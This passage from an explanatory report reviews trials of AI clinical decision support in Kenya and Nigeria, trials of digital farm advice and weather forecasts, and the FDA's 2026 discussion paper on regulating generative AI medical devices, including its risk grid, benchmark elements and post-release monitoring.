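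*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for advice, and they did in only about 60% of visits. Penda reviewed 100 of that version's answers and found none unsafe, though with a sample that small, up to 3% of all its answers could still have been unsafe.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the results from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

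| Kind of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These reductions are relative. For treatment, they imply that the physicians found errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

The physicians judged only what clinicians had written down. If an officer listens to a child's chest but does not record it, a reviewer may count the examination as missing. A prompt to write it down then removes the error without changing the child's care. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. The reviewers also often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the kind of error, so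 they agreed only modestly more often than by chance.

The results also depended on a lot of coaching. In the first month, before the coaching began, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many visits with an unresolved red alert as those without it, for whom the software ran silently. The reduction in treatment errors that month was only 4% and not statistically significant. Penda then appointed a skilled colleague in each clinic to help the others and told clinicians how their handling of alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might see much less benefit.

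Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better than the others. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer.

The calls showed that patients who had received medicines the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Some patients may go elsewhere when a clinician correctly refuses them an antibiotic, so a trial that counted such visits as failures could reward bad prescribing.

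Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including reports of one death in each group. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the software, running in the background, had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool issued red alerts recommending oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen these alerts, because early in the rollout red alerts did not appear reliably. They found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases it failed to suggest a safer alternative.

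OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and its employees helped to analyse the results.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

The next trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), had patients' health as its main outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The researchers gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, chosen at random, and the other 51 had the same records software without it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

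The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Neither the callers nor the patients knew who had been in the AI group. At least two Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event without seeing which group the clinician was in.

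| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the best estimate is that the tool lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23% (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the data are consistent with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

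The notes improved again. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan alike. But the trial found no significant difference in how clinicians prescribed malaria drugs or antibiotics for fever, or in how they handled high blood pressure and malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were small, and the one on fever included only 315 patients.

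Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost about $0.04 per patient. The $0.04 does not include the cost of building and maintaining the rest of the software.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 92% safe and appropriate and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases, which suggests that much good advice had little effect.

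An independent board monitored safety and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. It held an early review after the first 1,000 patients. The researchers set no rule for stopping early if the tool worked well, because it only advised clinicians. At the trial's overall rate, the first 1,000 patients would have had only about three serious adverse events, so the early review could have detected only a very dangerous fault.

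The trial recorded 33 serious events, and the reviewers attributed none to the tool. This is good evidence against frequent serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. The odds ratio for hospital admission or death was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so a near doubling of the odds remains possible.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

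Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool in the raw figures but less common in the adjusted estimate, probably because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had only 90 in the AI group and 585 in the control group. If patients at some clinics are sicker, or more likely to report a problem, the group with more patients from those clinics can have more failures even if the tool helps.

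The following invented example has two clinics and a tool that reduces failures by a fifth at both.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The tool looks harmful in the last row only because more of its patients came from clinic B, where failures are common. An adjusted analysis, which compares patients within each clinic, shows the benefit.

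The adjusted result is therefore the fairer comparison in the Kenyan trial too. Differences between individual clinical officers may also have contributed to the gap. But adjustment relies on a statistical model, and a result that changes direction after adjustment is harder for a clinic manager to trust. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by randomising clinicians separately within each clinic, as Penda did in the 2025 study.

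### Why better notes did not clearly improve health

Both studies found better notes but no clear change in patients' health. The simplest explanation is that treatment failure was too rare for a change to show. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which would have required the tool to prevent half of them.

The 2025 results suggest a much smaller effect. If clinicians' errors caused every treatment failure, and the tool prevented 13% of failures, in line with its effect on treatment errors, failures would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.74%. Detecting that difference would take about 128,000 patients, given the design effect the researchers assumed. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gives a similar figure of 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).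 The team considered extending the trial but decided against it because of the cost and effort.

Many patients in primary care also get better whatever the clinician does. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out that even much better reasoning may therefore change outcomes only slightly. This fits the results from Kenya, where physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits but only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure within two weeks. Some errors also cause harm later. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, would rarely cause a stroke within 14 days.

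Agweyu and colleagues suggest other reasons they may have underestimated the benefit. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so there was less to improve than in a typical clinic. Clinical officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could share ideas. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas coaching had been an important part of the 2025 study.

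Earlier use of AI Consult may also have made the difference between the trial's groups harder to detect. The 2025 rollout ended only four days before the trial began, and its users had learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool before and kept what they had learned.

It is also possible that the tool improved the notes more than the care. The evidence from Kenya can't rule this out, because the reviewers who rated the notes did not examine the patients.

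The lack of clear health benefits extends beyond Kenya. In *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*, Marcus reports that cardiologist Eric Topol, who is usually more optimistic about medical AI, reviewed the research and found very little evidence that LLMs improve health outcomes.

### Three ways to judge the same care plans

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether reviewers who read notes reach the same conclusions as doctors who see the patient. The study included 660 patients and 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

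Each health worker examined a patient and wrote a care plan. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which one had LLM help. The LLM's advice never affected anyone's care, so this design is suitable for testing a product on real patients before release.

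The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. The researchers then compared the plans on three measures.

| Yardstick | What it was based on | Effect of the LLM's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians at the clinic | Examining and treating the patient | Little or no improvement |
| Laboratory tests | Whether the patient had malaria, a urinary infection or anaemia | Fewer unnecessary malaria tests, more unnecessary tests for the other two, no clear rise in cases found |
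| Academic doctors | Reading the notes and test results | Clear improvement |

By all three measures, the health workers' original plans needed improvement. The clinic physicians found an error in 64% of them, and the LLM's advice lowered that share by only about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The advice reduced missing medicines and missing care instructions by two to three percentage points each, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

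Like the physicians' assessments, the laboratory results showed only small gains. After reading the advice, health workers added 27 anaemia tests and 15 tests for urinary infections, and one of each was positive. They removed 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the LLM had advised waiting for a positive result before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these three conditions barely changed.

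The academic doctors reviewed 59 patients, and the advice lowered the share of plans in which they found an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. But the clinic physicians found no significant improvement for the same patients. The researchers had chosen patients whose plans the clinic physicians had rated as especially harmful or very different from each other, so the 16-point improvement does not apply to patients in general.

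Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM often recommended more treatment for them, and the academic doctors expected more benefit from this than the clinic physicians did. The academic doctors had more training and may have given more weight to the long-term danger, while the clinic physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that the patients would keep taking the medicine. The study did not follow the patients' health, so it doesn't show who was right.

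The clinic physicians were also an imperfect standard. About 11% of the patients in the anaemia analysis had abnormal blood tests, and the physicians had failed to order a test for most of them. Laboratory tests are more objective, but the study used them for only three conditions and took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon.

The health workers did little to filter out bad advice. The LLM made about 3.8 suggestions per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions. Of those they followed, 58% brought the plan closer, which is only slightly better than choosing at random.

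Poor notes were part of the problem. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that made the plan less like the physician's. A better model might make better suggestions from the same notes, but it can't account for symptoms that nobody recorded.

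A developer who relied only on people reading notes would have concluded that this system worked well. A trial that can't measure health directly should include at least one check that doesn't depend on what the system's users wrote, such as a laboratory test or a second examination.

### Farm trials of AI advice

No finished randomised trial appears to have measured how a generative AI adviser affects harvests or incomes, though several are under way. In Abate's Kenyan trial of FarmerChat, farmers get the app, a video meant to raise their ambitions, both, or neither, with 150 villages in each group. Harvests and income are only secondary outcomes.

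A trial in Ethiopia measures farm productivity as a main outcome. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), it covers 317 villages and about 2,600 households and runs until January 2028. In one group of villages, only the government's extension agents learn to use FarmerChat. In a second group, the agents also introduce it to farmers. A third group is the control.

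In northern Nigeria, a trial in 240 maize-growing villages will measure fertiliser use, yields and profit margins. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* describes all the farmers in the study as having access to the AI tool. The trial may therefore show which way of presenting advice works best, but not whether AI advice is better than none.

None of these three trials lists pesticide use or crop damage among its main outcomes. This is a serious gap, since one wrong herbicide killed the sesame farmer's whole crop in Anhui. Even a trial too small to measure how often this happens can investigate every report of a dead crop. Agronomists could compare the farmer's account with the chatbot's records within days and pause the service for that crop if the advice was wrong.

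### What older phone services suggest

Trials of older phone services, which did not use generative AI, give an idea of how large an effect to expect. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) examines Ama Krushi, a free service that sends recorded farming advice to rice growers in the Indian state of Odisha. Farmers can also phone in a question and get a recorded answer from an agronomist within a few days.

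The researchers recruited 13,675 farmers and offered the service to a randomly chosen half. They surveyed the first 5,204 farmers over two seasons. Access to the service raised rice yields by an average of 1.7% and the total harvest by 4.1%. At the state's average yield, a 1.7% increase is about 40 kg of rice per hectare. Cole and colleagues also cite an analysis of seven digital farm services in Asia and Africa that found an average yield increase of 4%.

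Some farmers benefited more than the average. In areas with too little rain in the second year, farmers with the service were 21% less likely to lose more than half their crop. But the service made almost no difference where rivers flooded early in the season. Three of the four researchers work for or sit on the board of Precision Development, which created the service, although they registered the trial publicly.

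Text messages have even smaller effects on each farmer but cost very little to send. AgriFocus Africa's *Harnessing the benefits of digital agriculture for smallholder farmers in East Africa* describes six text-message programmes that reached more than 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. It concludes that the programmes had modest effects but could still be very good value.

Some reported gains from AI services are far larger. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* cites yield increases of 1.6 times and profit gains of up to 4.7 times for Virtual Agronomist, an AI adviser used in seven African countries. Farmers who choose to use a new app may already be more skilled than other farmers or have more money for fertiliser, so a randomised comparison is needed to show how much of the gain comes from the tool. If the tool raised yields by 60%, a trial in a few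 dozen villages could confirm it.

Detecting a realistic effect takes many more farmers. Suppose the standard deviation of yields across farms is 40% of the average. A trial that assigned each farmer separately would then need about 3,100 farmers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4% increase. A trial that assigned whole villages, with ten farmers in each and a correlation of 0.1 between yields in the same village, would need about 6,000 farmers in 600 villages. Detecting a 1.7% increase would take more than five times as many farmers with either design.

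The Ethiopian trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 21% in annual farm revenue. If FarmerChat raises revenue by only 4%, the trial will probably find no significant effect, but that wouldn't mean the app doesn't work. The trial can detect smaller changes in farming practices, such as a rise of 3.5 percentage points in the share of farmers who use chemical fertiliser, though using more fertiliser is an improvement only if the advice was right for the field.

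Profits are even harder to measure because they vary so much between farms. Cole and colleagues calculated that they would have needed a survey about ten times as large to measure the effect on profits precisely.

Satellites may make large trials cheaper. Cole and colleagues harvested and weighed 1,247 sample plots, then trained a model on these measurements to estimate all the farmers' yields from satellite images. The estimates showed a benefit in the first year but none in the second. One problem was that the researchers had mapped each plot only at the start, while farmers changed how much land they planted from year to year.

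### Trials of weather forecasts

Testing is more advanced for weather forecasts than for chatbots, although the best evidence comes from a forecast not described as AI. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* describes a 2022 trial in 250 villages in the state of Telangana. Farmers in 100 villages received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival about 40 days ahead, farmers in 50 were offered insurance, and farmers in the other 100 received nothing.

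Farmers' response to the forecast depended on when they had expected the monsoon. Those who learned that it would come later than they thought planted 22% less land, while those who learned that it would come earlier planted 21% more. Averaging the two groups would have hidden most of the effect. Households that received the forecast also spent 7% more on food per person than the comparison group.

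Profits fell by an estimated $341 among farmers for whom the forecast was bad news and rose by an estimated $493 among those for whom it was good news, though both estimates are imprecise and leave out farms hit by severe floods. Lower profits in one season do not mean that the farmers who cut back chose badly, so a trial of forecasts should also record farmers' beliefs, planting decisions and household welfare.

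PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised comparison in Odisha for India's 2025 programme of AI monsoon forecasts. Farmers in 57 blocks (local administrative areas) received voice calls and text messages, while those in 61 blocks received only texts. The researchers surveyed 2,058 farmers about their planting and harvests. The registry lists the study as completed but gives no results. Since both groups received the forecast, the comparison can measure only the effect of adding voice calls.

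The state could not phone everyone at once, so it chose the first blocks at random, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*. Other developers can do the same when a service lacks the capacity to reach everyone. A lottery is a fair way to decide who gets the service first, and it creates a control group without withholding anything the service could have delivered.

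### Are trials too slow for AI?

Many developers object that a model will be out of date before its trial ends. The AI Consult trial, for example, used GPT-4o, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. Two months earlier, the physicians in Wu and colleagues' experiment were already using GPT-5.4. A newer model might give better advice, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time.

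Recruiting nearly 10,000 patients took only 12 weeks, and follow-up took another two. Analysis, writing and peer review took the remaining ten months. Researchers could shorten the delay by preparing the analysis code during the trial and releasing the main results as soon as they have checked them.

Clinicians followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts in full, although reviewers considered most of the alerts sound. A more accurate model would not by itself persuade clinicians to act, and it would not make treatment failures common enough to measure in 10,000 patients. A trial's findings about training, alert design and people's habits can remain useful after the model changes.

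Safety results carry over less well to a new model, which may make different mistakes, so a developer can't assume it is safe because the old one was. Repeating the whole trial for every update would be impractical, but a reasonable compromise is to repeat the cheaper tests each time, including written cases and a silent run on live records. AI Consult already has a mode that records its alerts without showing them. If the new model raises very different alerts, or if clinicians will see them in a new way, the developer should run another trial before releasing the update to everyone.

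Another option is to keep randomising. A large clinic network could give each update to a random half of its clinicians for a few weeks, with the same outcome measures and safety board each time. Each round would be too small to detect a modest change in health, but it could detect a sudden rise in bad prescriptions.

The objection is stronger in farming, where researchers must wait for the harvest and one season may be unusual. By the time the Ethiopian trial ends in 2028, FarmerChat will probably run on different models than it started with. In that case, the trial will measure the effect of access to a changing service, which is still useful to a government deciding whether to pay for it. To interpret the result, researchers will need a record of which version each farmer used and when. They should also report the first season's results without waiting for the second, since farmers are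 already using these services.

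## What regulators ask for before release

The law requires developers to provide evidence before releasing some AI products, but they can release others without testing. The rules depend mainly on the product's intended use.

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA regulates the device, not the AI inside it, a principle it restated in August 2026, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A product that uses an LLM to adjust insulin doses needs permission, even though the same LLM would need none to draft emails. Congress has excluded some health software from the definition of a medical device, including administrative tools and some programs that advise clinicians who can check the programs' reasoning.

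OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, so it released the product without FDA clearance. The product's advice can still determine whether someone with severe asthma goes to hospital.

### Clearance by similarity to an existing device

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the developer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The American Hospital Association puts the share at over 96% in a letter covered by the trade magazine 24x7.

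To be equivalent, the new device must have the same intended use as the old one. Its technology may differ, as long as the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and the data show that it is as safe and effective as the old device. The older device does not have to use AI, according to FDA draft guidance that Innolitics reproduces. A device with no suitable older device to compare it to can go through the De Novo route, which creates a new category. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

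The tests can be fairly small. In 2018 the FDA used its De Novo route to authorise ContaCT, software that alerts specialists to a possible stroke on a brain scan. The main evidence was a study that compared the software with two specialists on 300 past scans. Later stroke products could use ContaCT as their point of comparison.

Relying on a new device's similarity to an earlier one avoids repeating work, but small losses in performance can add up. If each of five successive devices were two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80%, although no single drop would look large.

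Similarity is also weak evidence that patients do better. An audit published in *PLOS Digital Health* in 2026 covered 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared and found that only three had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. FDA clearance is therefore very weak evidence of better health. The other devices may still be useful, and some, such as a program that accurately measures a heart chamber, may not need their own trials. The audit may also have missed studies that companies never published.

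According to Medical Device Network, the FDA noted in 2025 that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which do not predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

Few generative AI products have gone through this process. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared one from UpDoc in December 2025 through the 510(k) route. The product uses an LLM to converse with patients, but treatment follows a fixed protocol and a clinician supervises. MedTech Dive, however, reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The reports may conflict because UpDoc's product is cleared but not on sale, or because MedTech Dive doesn't count an LLM that only handles the conversation.

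### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions for the public. According to the FDA's web page for it, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. A developer can't satisfy the FDA just by following the paper, but it is the most detailed account so far of the evidence the agency may want.

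The paper deals with a difficulty that older devices did not have, because nobody can test every conversation with a chatbot. A program that looks for strokes receives one kind of image and gives one kind of answer. The law firm Crowell explains in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) that a chatbot can receive almost any message, carry out several tasks and answer the same question in different ways.

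Testing doctors poses the same difficulty, since no exam covers every patient they will meet. The FDA therefore suggests a "competency-based" approach, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The product would first go through a broad set of tests, then be shown to work under clinical conditions, and finally be checked while in use. Testers would examine the finished product, not just the underlying model.

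### The two-axis risk grid

How much evidence a product needs would depend on its place on a grid. One axis, activity, is how far the software directs or takes action. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The table gives the four positions on the activity axis. The examples are the FDA's, except the one for supervised action, which is invented.

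| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A score for a patient's risk of heart disease |
| Gives information that directs action | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Takes action under a clinician's supervision | Preparing a prescription that a doctor must approve |
| Takes action on its own | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat |

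Software that acts more independently is not always riskier, because risk also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Software that only advises whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks as high-risk because a mistake could kill. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks as low-risk. Prescribing antibiotics for strep throat is also less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

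Several details could change a product's place on the grid, though adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation does not make it less directive. The same output may be riskier for a patient than for a clinician, or for a generalist than for a specialist, because patients and generalists are less able to spot an error. A measurement that nobody can check may rank high even if it comes with no recommendation. The FDA would also consider how a whole conversation might develop, since a chat that starts with general information can end with an instruction.

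The FDA has not placed ChatGPT Health on the grid, nor AI Consult, the tool that Penda Health's clinics use in Kenya. ChatGPT Health gives information that directs action when it tells someone to go to the emergency department or wait two days. It would belong near the severe end because a mistake can be fatal and the user usually has no medical training.

AI Consult's red alerts also direct clinical action, and some concern dangerous conditions, such as an infant with low oxygen. But a clinical officer has examined the patient and makes the decision, which should place the tool somewhat lower. How much lower depends on whether the officer can recognise bad advice, which the health workers in Abaluck and colleagues' study often could not. A developer who claims a lower place because a human checks the output should have to show that the human catches bad advice.

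Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the grid does not settle whether a product is a device, how the grid's positions correspond to Classes I to III, or which tests each position would require.

### The ten benchmark elements

The FDA lists ten abilities that a benchmark might cover, the last of which applies only to agents. Developers would choose the ones that fit the product's intended use and risk.

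| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | How soon the product reacts as a case develops, and whether it sends too few or too many people for urgent care |
| Staying within its purpose | Whether manipulation, hidden instructions or a long chat can draw it off course, and whether it refuses too much |
| Knowing its limits | False confidence when information is disputed or out of date |
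| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, and patients with special needs |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and whether it settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, units, and implausible values |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the user, and encouragement of too much trust |
| Consistency | Repeated runs, reworded questions and facts in a different order |
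| Results across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Acting safely | Staying within set limits, noticing faulty tools, and asking a human before taking a step that can't be undone |

This covers far more than a medical exam does. It would also cover how well a chatbot gathers information, which the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health could not measure because Ramaswamy and colleagues told the chatbot to ask no questions. Counting needless emergency referrals as errors would stop a developer from passing with a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital.

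The developer would set the methods and pass marks in advance, and experts independent of the developer would judge the answers. An LLM could act as a judge if it met the same standard of independence. The FDA also warns that public benchmarks may have leaked into training data, may have become too easy, or may not represent real patients.

It is less clear how to combine ten results. If a good product has a 95% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. Averaging the scores would avoid this, but it would also let excellent communication make up for missed emergencies. It would be better to set a stricter pass mark for the safety elements and use enough cases to measure them precisely.

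Setting pass marks also requires knowing what a good answer is. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that the FDA should have dealt with this first. A developer normally derives pass marks from written design requirements, but the paper does not explain how to write requirements for a product whose answers vary. Lenz also doubts the new vocabulary helps, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device engineers already call verification and validation.

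### Five forms of clinical confirmation

A product that passes its benchmarks may still fail with real patients, so the FDA describes five ways to check it under clinical conditions. They run from the least to the most demanding:

1. Running the product on past inputs from real patients, with some synthetic data where real data are scarce.
2. Running a silent trial on live cases.
3. Having trained actors play patients who consult it.
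4. Having clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Running a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Some products would not need a prospective study. Past records may be enough to test a program that calculates a dose from laboratory results. They are less suitable for testing a chatbot, because they contain only patients' answers to a human clinician's questions, and the chatbot might have asked different ones. Conversations with actors playing patients are a better test of a chatbot because the actors can answer new questions.

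But even actors may make a chatbot look too good, because a trained actor knows the case and has no decision to make afterwards. In Bean and colleagues' Oxford experiment, users left out important symptoms and often failed to act on good advice. Of the five forms, only a prospective study would reliably show what people do with the advice. A version of the Oxford experiment would be a cheaper addition to the list.

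The FDA also asks what to compare a product with. According to the law firm WSGR, the options include a medical reference standard, the consensus of a panel of clinicians, and a median clinician. The agency asks whether the fair comparison is sometimes the care patients would get without the product, such as a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. Where a clinician uses the product, the test could measure how well the two perform together.

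These choices could decide whether a product passes. A chatbot that matches a median clinician overall might still miss emergencies that almost any clinician would catch, so the most dangerous cases should have their own comparison.

The FDA also has not decided how many cases these studies should include. It acknowledges that they may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks how developers should choose sample sizes.

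### Accepting less certainty before release

The most disputed question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before release if the developer monitors it more closely afterwards. The paper describes three kinds of monitoring. Developers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule or after a change, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for a decline in performance as patients or data change.

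Innolitics favors trading pre-release studies for monitoring after release. It argues that a study tests one version on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the product, and can catch failures that nobody predicted. These are good arguments, though Innolitics sells help with FDA applications and has campaigned for this change since 2024.

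Monitoring after release is a poor substitute for testing before it when errors are rare but severe. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a week and gives dangerous advice in one in 1,000 of them, or 100 a week. Clinicians who review 300 randomly chosen conversations a week have a 26% chance of seeing at least one of these. On average, they would find the first after about four weeks, when nearly 400 people had received dangerous advice. Reviewing more conversations about chest pain or suicide would speed this up, but some people would still receive dangerous advice before reviewers found the problem.

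User reports may not fill the gap. In a letter about an earlier FDA request, the American Hospital Association notes that the agency's reporting system has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The association suggests adding ways to report an unstable algorithm or a mismatch between the training data and real patients. Omissions are especially hard to report because a patient may never learn which test the chatbot should have recommended.

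The FDA also might not use the trade even if it adopted it. Lenz points out that existing guidance already lets data collected after release settle some questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to rely on such data. Lenz adds that the new monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

The FDA is trying something similar on a small scale. Its TEMPO pilot lets selected companies offer certain digital health products to patients before authorisation while they collect data on how the products perform. One participant is Limbic, whose product is for people with depression, according to Innolitics.

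A reasonable rule would be to accept more uncertainty only about errors that are mild, reversible and easy to notice. For example, a developer could learn after release whether users find a chatbot's explanations clear, but should establish before release whether it recognises a heart attack.

### What the comments disagreed about

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, care providers and device companies.

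The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes much of the business world's case in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the idea of a two-axis grid but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because the line between informing and directing is unclear. It opposes using the grid to decide a device's class or its route to market, which existing law already governs. It also warns that sharp boundaries would reward companies for designing around a category instead of reducing risk.

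The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it says suggests a general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of particular tasks, such as taking a patient's history or recognising when to refer someone. The objection is sound, because a high score on medical knowledge is weak evidence that a product recognises emergencies. But the FDA's ten elements are already fairly specific, so the practical difference may be small.

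The disagreement over patients is more serious. The Chamber argues that a product should not count as riskier simply because patients use it, and gives the example of a tool that collects information for a future appointment. That example is convincing because a clinician will see the information before anyone acts on it. But the Oxford experiment supports the FDA's caution about products that tell patients what to do now, because participants were poor at judging a chatbot's suggestions.

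Doctors and hospitals are more concerned with responsibility. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to answer for the safety and performance of generative devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation. It also maintains, in its general AI policy, that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for harm caused by the systems' failures.

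Developers control the model and can run tests that no clinic could afford, but hospitals choose where to use a product, how to train staff and which alarm threshold to set. Wong and colleagues' results for the Epic sepsis model differed so much between hospitals that a developer could not have determined from its own tests whether the model would work in each one.

Device makers and hospitals had already disagreed about monitoring when the FDA asked about it in 2025. Healthcare Dive reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposed detailed new rules and considered existing quality requirements sufficient. The same division appeared after the FDA's 2024 meeting on generative AI. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed thought the agency's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology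 wanted the FDA to update its routes to market.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates devices, and a chatbot that diagnoses and prescribes could fall under both systems or neither. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance took several more years.

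### Retesting when the model changes

A product can change after release even if its developer does nothing. Many medical products send questions to an LLM that another company runs and may update.

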